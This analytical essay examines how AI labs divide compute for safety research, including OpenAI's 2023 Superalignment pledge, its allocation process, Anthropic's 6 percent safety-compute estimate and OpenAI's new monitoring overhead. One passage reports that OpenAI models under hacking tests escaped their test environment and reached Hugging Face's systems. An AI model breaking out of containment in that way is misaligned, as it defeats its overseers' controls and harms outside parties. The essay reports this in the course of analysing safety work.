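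If all safety work counts, the difference could disappear. Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He included the people who build guardrails and investigate misuse, and he described training models to answer properly and monitoring their use after release. Most of this resembles work that OpenAI treated as separate in 2023. Kolter counted people, so his figure can't show how much compute they used.

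A broad definition makes the promise easy to keep. In the earlier illustration, the pledge came to 2 percent of OpenAI's use over four years. A company that used 5 percent of its compute on safety of every kind would deliver two and a half times the promised amount, even if none of it went to superintelligence. Kwon's statement that OpenAI was upholding the commitment may therefore be true by his definition, but that would be weak evidence that the company did what it had announced.

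The deadline also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI broke the pledge. The four years end in July 2027, and the announcement set no minimum for any one year, so on a literal reading a shortage in 2023 and 2024 could not have broken the pledge. If total use tripled every year, as in the illustration, OpenAI could deliver the entire amount in the fourth year with about 3 percent of that year's compute.

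Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. The report is secondhand, and she may have meant only that giving so much compute to one team was unrealistic. Still, the remark fits poorly with Kwon's account, in which OpenAI was keeping the promise in 2024. If other teams had been using the promised compute for safety, she could have told Leike so.

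OpenAI hasn't clearly broken the literal promise, but it has replaced a difficult purpose with a much easier one and said that was what it meant all along. People who joined because of the compute commitment had good reason to expect the team to get a large part of that compute.

### The case for moving safety researchers into other teams

OpenAI's decision to disperse the team is consistent with the company-wide reading. If safety is part of every research team's job, the compute for it can come from every team's budget. Two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts saw merit in dispersing the team. They thought separating Superalignment from other research might have been a problem from the start, partly because it could set the two groups against each other.

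The change could have given some researchers more compute. A safety researcher who works with the people training a new model may be able to add an experiment to their run, on their chips, without asking executives for flex compute. This could be more useful than a separate budget on the company's oldest cluster. It would also give the researcher earlier access to the most capable models, which Leike's plan depended on.

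Holmes also gave reasons for doubt. The new structure seemed to concentrate more power under Altman. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but the committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the board's eight members.

Integration can also make it harder for safety researchers to get compute. A researcher whose experiment would delay a product may have to ask for chips from the manager responsible for releasing it on time. Leike at least had a team budget he could call too small. Once his researchers belonged to other groups, managers could turn down their experiments one at a time without cutting a safety budget.

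Some work may also not have been moved to another team. Rosie Campbell testified at the 2026 trial that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Kokotajlo had told Goldman that August that many of OpenAI's other researchers on long-term risks had already left, so the company had fewer people to use whatever compute it still meant to provide for superintelligence alignment.

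### Four explanations of the shortage

The company-wide reading doesn't explain why the Superalignment team itself had so little compute. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders never meant to provide the compute | A shortage from the first quarter, even when chips were available | Executives' messages from before the announcement |
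| Customers and model training took the chips | Refusals for other research teams too, with some relief when new chips arrived | Decisions on every team's flex requests |
| Nobody turned the pledge into a budget | Confusion about how much was due, and a new contest for chips every quarter | The budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 |
| The team lost its most powerful advocate | Better access before November 2023 than after | The team's monthly requests and grants |

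OpenAI has published none of these records. The most useful evidence is the disagreement among Kahn's sources about timing. Five said access to compute worsened after the November 2023 board crisis, and one said it had been a problem from the beginning.

These accounts can be reconciled. All of the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent, even in the four and a half months before the crisis, and the five who said that access got worse weren't claiming that it had been good. An explanation therefore has to account for a large gap from the outset and, if the majority is right, a decline over the last six months.

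#### The loss of an advocate

Sutskever's loss of influence best explains the decline. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He also seems to have believed in the work. In his trial testimony, he called it the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

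Sutskever's relations with Altman were already worse than colleagues may have realized. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote. He was therefore considering it at least seven months before he and Leike announced the pledge. If Altman didn't know, Sutskever could have kept his influence until the crisis and then lost it very quickly.

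The team may also have lost support on the board. Two independent directors resigned after Altman returned, and Campbell testified that she was concerned that the new members lacked the same kind of safety experience. Leike was now leading the team alone and could plausibly have had trouble winning arguments about chips that winter, although nobody has produced evidence that executives punished the team.

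Access may also have seemed to get worse because the team's needs grew faster than its supply. The team was new in July 2023 and still hiring, so it probably wanted to run more and larger experiments by the following spring. Suppose it asked for 100 chips in the fall and got 60, then asked for 300 in the spring and got 90. Its supply would have grown by half, but the share of its requests that OpenAI met would have fallen from 60 to 30 percent. Researchers would naturally describe this as a worsening shortage, even if executives were no less generous than before.

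Sutskever's absence can't explain the original gap, even if it caused the whole decline. During the team's first months, he was chief scientist, sat on the board and had coauthored the promise, yet OpenAI still gave the team far less than 20 percent.

#### Competition from customers and model training

A general shortage of chips could explain both the early gap and the later decline if demand grew faster than OpenAI's capacity. It also fits the researcher's account of working mostly on the oldest cluster while better chips went to projects that made money.

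OpenAI's side at the trial also argued more broadly for commercial work. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute, like that supplied by Microsoft through its deals with OpenAI. On this view, the company's commercial success helps safety researchers by paying for the chips they use.

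This argument is reasonable for future compute, but the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI already had or had ordered, so the company didn't need to raise more money to provide the chips. A promise like this is also supposed to protect the team from competition with more urgent work, so such competition might explain why OpenAI let the team go short of compute, but would hardly excuse it.

Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected Superalignment's flex requests, but his article gives no rejection rate for any team, so readers can't compare Superalignment with other research teams. A general shortage would be the obvious explanation if executives refused 80 percent of every team's requests. If they refused 80 percent of Superalignment's but only 20 percent of the others', they must have considered Superalignment's requests less valuable or less urgent.

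#### A promise without a budget

The best-supported explanation for the early gap is that OpenAI had not defined a budget. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, according to one of Kahn's sources, and the team depended on the ordinary quarterly budgets and flex requests. If OpenAI had reserved a specific number of chip-hours, Leike could have compared his team's use with that number. Without one, he had to argue each time that his experiments deserved chips more than somebody else's.

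The announcement lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors. According to Kahn's sources, though, Murati and other executives decided on requests for extra chips. As chief scientist, Sutskever may have had a say in the quarterly budgets, but it isn't known whether anyone responsible for those budgets worked out what the promise would require before he and Leike published it. Executives could have approved the announcement sincerely and then found every quarter that they had other uses for the chips.

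This explanation has a weakness too. An executive who knew about the public promise didn't need an exact formula to approve a request from a team that was obviously far below 20 percent. And a company might leave a promise vague to avoid being held to it, so the lack of a budget is also compatible with bad faith.

#### A promise that leaders never meant to keep

Murati's reported remark is the strongest evidence for this explanation, since it suggests that at least one senior executive never expected the team to get the compute. Leike's description of the project as an effective retention tool and his earlier statement that OpenAI chose 20 percent partly to show that it was serious also support this explanation. The pledge helped the company attract and keep researchers, whether or not the company ever provided the chips.

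But people can make an unrealistic promise in good faith. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI decided not to keep the commitment, which fits a later change of mind at least as well as a plan to deceive. A small first-year budget could even have been part of an honest plan, because Leike said in mid-2023 that the team's methods weren't ready to run at scale. Refusing to tell the team when larger amounts would arrive would fit less well with such a plan.

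Some former employees came to distrust OpenAI's leaders for reasons beyond the pledge. Saunders (2024) told the Senate that he resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence by itself. Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for leaving. Their views are relevant to how far people should trust OpenAI's promises, but don't show what executives intended in July 2023.

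The most likely explanation is that OpenAI made a public promise without budgeting for it, so the team had to compete for chips with customers and model training from the start. Sutskever's loss of influence probably made the team's position worse. Together, these account for what all of Kahn's sources said without assuming that OpenAI deliberately deceived anyone. But this is an inference from a few people's recollections, and the company's budgets could disprove it.

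### The trial and the missing accounting

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. All three men and Sutskever testified at a three-week trial in April and May 2026. Safety was a major theme, but press coverage doesn't seem to include any testimony about the 20 percent pledge.

The verdict didn't settle the question either. On May 18, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. Kolter had testified that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, three months after the company dissolved the Superalignment team, so his experience doesn't cover the period in dispute.

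OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting of the pledge. Senator Brian Schatz, who had signed the 2024 letter, sent Altman 20 more written questions after a hearing in May 2025 but did not ask about the 20 percent again, according to the hearing record published by the U.S. Senate (2025). When Schatz asked whether OpenAI would commit to regular public disclosures about its operations, Altman cited its published research, its safety specifications and its reports on individual models, but gave no figure for safety compute. Senator Edward Markey asked how much energy OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.1, which would have allowed a rough estimate of the compute. Altman's answer did not include a number.

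OpenAI has reported on other promises. In the same set of answers, Altman linked to a progress update on the safety commitments that OpenAI and other companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A similar report on the 20 percent pledge would need to give the total compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the amount it has since used to work on aligning superintelligence, not counting other safety research. The first figure should be in the company's contracts and chip records. The second will be harder to reconstruct, because no single team has had a budget for that work since May 2024.

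## How labs have shared out compute since 2024

With the Superalignment team gone, research on aligning superintelligence at OpenAI depends on how managers divide chips among all research projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating chips "pain and suffering", according to Fortune (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, helps allocate them and has given the most detailed public descriptions of the process.

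### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Chen explained the process in a 2025 episode of the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. About 500 people worked in research at the time, so most projects must have been small, even if a few, such as training the next main model, had large teams.

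Staff can also learn from the ranking what their leaders value. Chen said that he wanted people to learn the priorities from what he and Pachocki told them and also "through the way that we allocate compute". Researchers deciding what to propose next probably pay more attention to the allocation, because leaders can praise every project but have to take chips from one to give more to another.

Chen said the hardest decisions concern projects that OpenAI can't fund for now. He also said researchers are "very creative" in making backroom deals to get GPUs, so the official ranking doesn't fully determine who gets them.

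Chen's reviews are more frequent than the quarterly budget rounds that Fortune described in 2024, though he didn't say that each one changes how many chips a team gets. An experiment that takes three months will go through one to three reviews before it produces a result. If each review does change a team's share, any project with unimpressive early results would be at a disadvantage.

By June 2026, OpenAI was concentrating its compute on fewer projects. Chen told Latent Space, in *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), that the company was trying to make allocation more "directive". He outlined an arrangement with three parts:

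1. Each research organization within OpenAI ties a small number of bets, perhaps three to five, to the company's main research plan.
2. Leaders give these bets large blocks of compute.
3. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can spend on projects they believe in or use to adjust the amounts that leaders have prescribed.

The flexible pools leave some room for ideas that Chen and Pachocki rank low, but a researcher with such an idea now has to persuade a manager. Chen said that staff respect the judgment of OpenAI's research managers because they are often the people who did the best research. He also said that researchers with strong evidence had changed leaders' minds, and that some of their projects had become core parts of the plan.

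Chen listed three main areas of research: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason with that knowledge; and "alignment and post-training". Post-training is the later stage that turns a model into a usable assistant, and RLHF is one example. Chen therefore grouped alignment with work that has obvious product value. He didn't say how many of the projects in that area concerned safety. If most of them improved the product, a safety project with no product value would have to rely on a manager's flexible pool.

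### Researchers' complaints about compute credits

Researchers outside OpenAI's main projects have described the system less favorably. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report from February, cites 10 current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, whereas every researcher at Google Brain had been entitled to a credit. Several people close to OpenAI said that over the previous months, researchers who didn't work on language models had often been refused compute or given too little to show whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had also wound down other projects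 unrelated to language models.

A former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to support other kinds of research but made it very hard to direct resources to them. The former employee said researchers on those projects "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Chen rejected this account. He told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that had started from researchers' own ideas.

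Both accounts could be accurate. A long-term project on language models counts as foundational research for Chen, but its success does not help a colleague who studies something else. Most projects can also get far less compute than the average. Suppose a lab has 30,000 chips for 300 research projects, or an average of 100 chips each. If ten main projects take 80 percent of the chips, the other 290 share 6,000 and get about 21 each. Chen could then be right that hundreds of projects had compute, as could a researcher who needed 60 chips for a convincing test and said that OpenAI had not provided enough.

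The Financial Times report is good evidence that people outside the language-model teams had trouble getting chips, because it draws on 10 people and Chen, in replying, did not deny that executives turned down requests. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because none of the people it cites named a safety project that had failed to get compute. Safety researchers who study language models may have been among those favored, at least when their work helped the main models.

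Competition seems to have narrowed the priorities further. In the Core Memory interview, recorded days after Google released Gemini 3 and published on December 1, 2025, Chen said that a lab should not get caught up in matching its rivals' latest releases. That month, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, The Irish Times reported. Chen may have been right about what makes good long-term research, but OpenAI was also a business that had to keep its users.

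Serving those users also takes chips. In a video described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard for OpenAI to release new features and invest in research. A popular product can therefore leave less compute for the researchers who want to improve it. The DALL-E team felt short of resources even though image generation was using a lot of OpenAI's computing power.

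Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarizes an interview in which Brockman named only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems for users. OpenAI didn't have enough compute to support both fully. According to this summary, OpenAI had moved compute away from Sora without closing it, whereas Big Technology reported that the company had given up video generation. In both accounts, OpenAI redirected Sora's compute toward work its leaders ranked higher.

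### What the spending figures show

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 provide a rough check on Chen's claims. Measured against all of that spending, final training runs made up a much smaller share than other research:

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
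| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Chen said in the Core Memory interview that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training the model it finally releases. These figures are consistent with that, since other research cost about nine times as much as final runs. But besides exploration, "other research" includes failed runs, artificial training data and routine experiments to prepare the next release. If these made up half of it, exploratory research would have been about a third of OpenAI's compute spending, whereas Chen later claimed that long-term research received the majority.

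The split may also have changed since 2024. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to customers. By Gan's calculation, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent, or about $2.4 billion. The other $6.5 billion paid for research, model training, free use of Claude and its use by staff.

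That is about the same as the 26 percent that OpenAI spent on inference in 2024, but OpenAI's figure probably includes the cost of serving free users of ChatGPT, while Gan's excludes free users of Claude. Neither figure shows how much of the remaining compute went to safety research.

### Anthropic's single pool

Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", so managers can in principle move any chip between research, model development, customers and internal use. Because demand exceeds capacity, a safety experiment competes for chips with paying customers and other research, unless managers have reserved some for it.

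The filing makes it possible to estimate how strong that competition is. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, Forlini reported. It earned about two dollars for each dollar of compute. But most of that compute didn't serve paying customers. If their share was 27 percent, as in the half-year figures, the compute that served them cost about $1.5 billion, and

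revenue per dollar of customer compute = $11.6 billion ÷ $1.5 billion = about $7.70

By this estimate, a manager who gives $1 million worth of chips to research forgoes up to $7.7 million in sales. The real loss is probably smaller, because an additional customer would likely bring in less than the average one, and some customers would wait or accept slower service. The estimate also leaves out what research contributes to sales. People pay for Claude because earlier research made it useful, and without new research they would eventually switch to a better model.

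Capability researchers can use that last argument to defend their chips, and so can safety researchers whose work makes Claude more reliable. It is much less useful to a team studying a danger that may arise in five years. Anthropic also says it is focused on improving its ratio of revenue to compute. It could make its models more efficient, raise prices or attract better customers, but moving chips from long-term research to serving customers would raise the ratio faster.

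Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders some protection from this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the board.

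Outside investors in Anthropic who wanted fewer chips for safety research could not simply outvote the founders. But the same structure lets the founders and the board reduce that research if they change their minds, so it protects their discretion more than any team's compute. Much less is known about how Anthropic's managers rank research projects within the pool than about how OpenAI's do.

In practice, a lab's compute is not fully interchangeable. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. It warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that didn't suit its needs. Gan's example is computers built for training, which may be poorly suited to serving customers once the training ends.

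Anthropic has begun leasing data centers that partners will build and manage for it, under a program called Anthropic Direct, so that it depends less on its competitors. Forlini put the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. But Anthropic owes the rent whether or not its revenue grows as expected, so a disappointing year could force it to move chips from research to serving customers.

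### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta have said less in public about how individual researchers get chips. The most specific account of Google's current practice is Noam Shazeer's 2025 remark that leaders mostly allocate chips for Gemini from the top down. There seems to be no similar account of Meta's practice.

Estimates exist of how the parent companies divide their chips before the labs' researchers can compete for them. According to Epoch AI, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. About half of its machine learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and serves Gemini to business customers. DeepMind shared the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including the Gemini models that run in Google Cloud, used slightly less than half of the total. On that estimate,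 although Google had far more compute than OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, DeepMind may not have had more.

Meta also has a large business that competes with its AI lab for chips. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI compute to select posts and advertisements and about half for advanced AI, according to third-party estimates. Later that year, the company gave much higher priority to its new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while he was recruiting researchers. OpenAI had also used its 20 percent pledge to recruit researchers in 2023. Such promises suggest that company leaders expect researchers to choose jobs partly based on how many chips they will get.

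In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave a competitor the use of chips equal to almost half of xAI's supply at the end of 2025, which was perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, although xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. Apparently, a lab will rent out chips that its own researchers could have used if another company pays enough.

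### Whether compute changes what researchers work on

The clearest individual case is Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. He had led the company's research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He then wanted to study continuous learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek said he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

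Past success doesn't guarantee a researcher more compute. Tworek had led one of OpenAI's most successful projects, but he was still refused the chips for his next one. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the company's existing language models were more promising. The refusal was therefore partly a judgment about the idea. Even so, a researcher who disagrees with the chief scientist can't test a large idea unless the chief scientist grants the chips.

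The Financial Times linked two other departures to OpenAI's change of strategy, but neither was mainly about compute. Andrea Vallone's departure is the closest of the three to safety. She led research on model policy, which concerns how models should behave, and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham, who also left, had suggested that OpenAI was abandoning impartial research for work that promoted the company.

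Researchers who leave a large lab because they can't get enough chips may find even fewer elsewhere. In early 2026, several people left Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, and some returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggested that compute may have been a significant factor, since new labs don't have the large computing clusters of established ones. But a former OpenAI researcher in contact with the startup's employees told the magazine that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

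A startup can offer a particular researcher more usable compute than a much larger lab. If a lab with 100,000 research chips gives someone's idea 20 of them, that person would do better at a startup that has only 2,000 chips but gives the idea 500. An idea that needs 20,000 chips could go ahead only at the large lab, and only if its leaders supported it. Leaders therefore likely have the most control over research directions when experiments need the most compute.

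The history of OpenAI's reasoning models shows how much support from leaders can matter. Chen told Latent Space that even inside OpenAI, people asked why the company should try something new when its existing methods worked so well. He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to pursue reasoning, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. Leaders put resources into an unpopular idea before it had produced much, and long-term safety research would need them to do the same. But they had a strong commercial reason to back reasoning if they expected it to improve their models, and many safety projects don't offer that prospect.

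Teams also change direction for reasons other than compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, shifted its focus from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey said in the team's announcement that a complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were improving. He attributed the change to urgency and to what was likely to work, not to a shortage of chips.

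The cases from OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare because a team's reasons can overlap. Researchers who expect a project to lose its compute may start to see it as less promising, and managers may withhold compute because they already think it is unpromising. OpenAI could separate the two effects by using its own records to compare projects ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff, which should have been about equally promising. If researchers on projects just below the cutoff changed subjects or left much more often, the lack of compute would be the likely cause.

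## What share of compute safety research gets in 2026

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety work. It released the estimate on September 17, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* described it as a snapshot of how the company divides its resources.

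The estimate came out during a debate about slowing AI down, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate on a slower pace (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs track how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the labs allocate compute. Outsiders can check chips and power bills more easily than researchers' intentions, and Wheatley reported that Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

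Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that paid for R&D, which is an assumption, safety work's six percent share of R&D compute was worth about $200 million, or 3.6 percent of the company's total compute spending.

Anthropic expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together. The 6 percent figure is for a company still competing at full speed, and Anthropic did not present it as the right amount.

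### What the 12 percent figure measures

Anthropic also reported that, in the same week, about 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven R&D (research that AI agents carry out) went to safety work. That is about twice safety's share of compute in R&D as a whole.

EconoTimes reported this figure differently, writing that AI-driven R&D made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute. That would measure how much of the research compute AI agents use. Suppose a lab has 1,000 research chips. If agents use 200 of them, Anthropic's measure means that 24 of those 200 are used for safety work. EconoTimes' version would instead mean that agents use 120 of the 1,000 chips, with no indication of how many are used for safety.

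The 6 and 12 percent can't be added together either, because safety work by agents is part of both. But they can be combined to estimate safety's share of the remaining research, which people carry out more directly. If *a* is the fraction of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work, then

safety share of other R&D = (6% − 12% × *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If AI-driven work takes 20 percent of R&D compute, safety gets 4.5 percent of the rest, and if it takes 40 percent, safety gets only 2 percent. AI-driven work can't take much more than half, because otherwise its safety portion would exceed the total compute for safety. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, but that figure measures work, not compute, so it can't be used as the AI-driven share of compute.

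Safety's higher share of AI-driven research doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic favors safety when it gives work to agents. Large training runs use a lot of compute, and if the company counts most of them as directed by people, they lower safety's share of all R&D without affecting its share of AI-driven work. Safety researchers may also have more tasks that suit agents, such as running the same test on a model thousands of times.

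### How the counting rules affect the result

Anthropic counted mixed-purpose work as capability research, which lowers the safety share. Under this rule, a project like InstructGPT, which made GPT-3 both more truthful and more useful, would add nothing to the 6 percent. Managers find safety work easiest to fund when it also improves a product, so a lab that counts this way could leave a lot of useful safety research out of its published share.

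The company also left out safeguard classifiers, the programs that check whether people are misusing a model. This lowers the figure too, if classifiers count as safety. There is a good reason to exclude running classifiers from a measure of research, since checking millions of conversations is a routine part of serving customers and researchers don't learn much from it. That reason doesn't apply to developing better classifiers, which requires experiments.

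Because the figure covers a single week, it could be higher or lower than usual. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips at work on R&D and its safety teams use 60 of them, a share of 6 percent. If a large training run finishes and its 400 chips go to serving customers, the share rises to 10 percent, although the safety teams still use 60 chips. A week of intensive safety testing before a release would also raise the share. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether 6 percent was typical of Anthropic's summer, let alone its year.

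Anthropic also did the counting itself, and it has a reason to report a high number because it presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously. Deliberate exaggeration is less likely because Anthropic didn't count mixed-purpose work as safety, which a company that only wanted to look good probably would have done. But someone still had to decide which jobs were mixed-purpose, and outsiders can't repeat those decisions. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

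Anthropic cautioned that compute measures spending, not effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers may use less compute than a training run uses in a minute. If 15 percent of a lab's researchers work on safety and use 6 percent of its research compute, each uses on average a little more than a third as much as a colleague who doesn't work on safety. They may be short of chips, or they may have chosen questions that need fewer. The share alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require records of how much compute the safety teams requested and how much they received.

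### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The company said it would not bill customers for this. The figure is easy to confuse with the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety, but it measures only the added cost of monitoring the covered work.

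Two events led to the change. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed the company's responses under three headings: securing its research environments, expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and advancing alignment research. The 20 percent is compute used for monitoring, so it doesn't measure how much went to alignment research.

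An overhead is also measured against the work being monitored, not against the total. If a training job costs $100 and the monitoring adds $20, monitoring accounts for a sixth of the $120 bill. For the whole company,

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × *c* ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *c*)

where *c* is the fraction of compute, before adding the monitoring, that the system covers. If it covers 10 percent of OpenAI's compute, monitoring takes 2 percent of the new total. If it covers half, monitoring takes 9 percent, and it could never take more than 17 percent. The article doesn't give the fraction.

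The monitoring overhead matches the number in the 2023 pledge but has little to do with it. The pledge was for a fixed amount of research compute, whereas the monitoring system is a safeguard that runs alongside other work. The compute it uses rises and falls with that work, so a lab that doubled its riskiest training would also double its monitoring, and could report using twice as much compute for safety without starting any new safety experiments.

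OpenAI's 20 percent also doesn't show that it gives safety more than three times the share that Anthropic does, at 6 percent. Anthropic's figure covers research and leaves out the classifiers that guard against misuse, which resemble OpenAI's monitors more than safety experiments do. The percentages also have different bases, since OpenAI's is an addition to the cost of selected jobs and Anthropic's is a fraction of all R&D compute.

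Safety's share of compute can also depend on the week in which it is measured. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. If some of the chips for this training sat idle or went to customers, safety's share of the research compute in use would have risen during the pause, even if the safety teams had the same number of chips as before.

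### Comparing the published figures

No other leading lab is known to have released a figure like Anthropic's for safety research's share of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published 11 days before Anthropic's figures, describes how much the company's researchers use coding agents and how their work has changed, but not how the company divides its chips. There is also no well-known figure from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though one of them could have given one in a less prominent document.

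The percentages that people most often cite in this debate measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Measured against | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Work on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 |
| Former staff's estimate: 1 to 2% | The Superalignment team's compute | Apparently all of OpenAI's compute | The team's ten months, 2023–24 |
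| Anthropic: about 6% | Safety work, without mixed-purpose work | R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic: about 12% | The same | Compute used in AI-driven R&D | The same week |
| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% | Running a monitoring system | Compute cost of the work it covers | From August 2026 |

The Superalignment estimate and Anthropic's 6 percent are the easiest two figures to compare as shares of total compute. If R&D takes 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as assumed above, safety research gets 3.6 percent of the total, compared with 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI's Superalignment team. But the OpenAI estimate leaves out everyone who was aligning the company's current models, while Anthropic's figure covers the whole company, so the comparison can't show which lab gave safety research a larger share.

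### Deciding what counts as capability research

A better comparison would need a shared definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed one in November in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, through laws or voluntary commitments. Such a limit requires rules about which uses of compute count as improving capabilities.

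They set three requirements for a definition:

1. A large cut in the compute that counts as capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially.
2. This should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the limit.
3. The definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The safety exemption needs to be narrow because a broad one would invite companies to describe ordinary model improvement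 as safety research. If even the narrow categories cause too many disputes, Westover and Sheffield would consider counting one or both as capabilities activities.

They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss a real capability project. This makes sense for a limit on capabilities, because a misclassified safety project uses up some of the company's allowance, while a misclassified capability project escapes the limit altogether.

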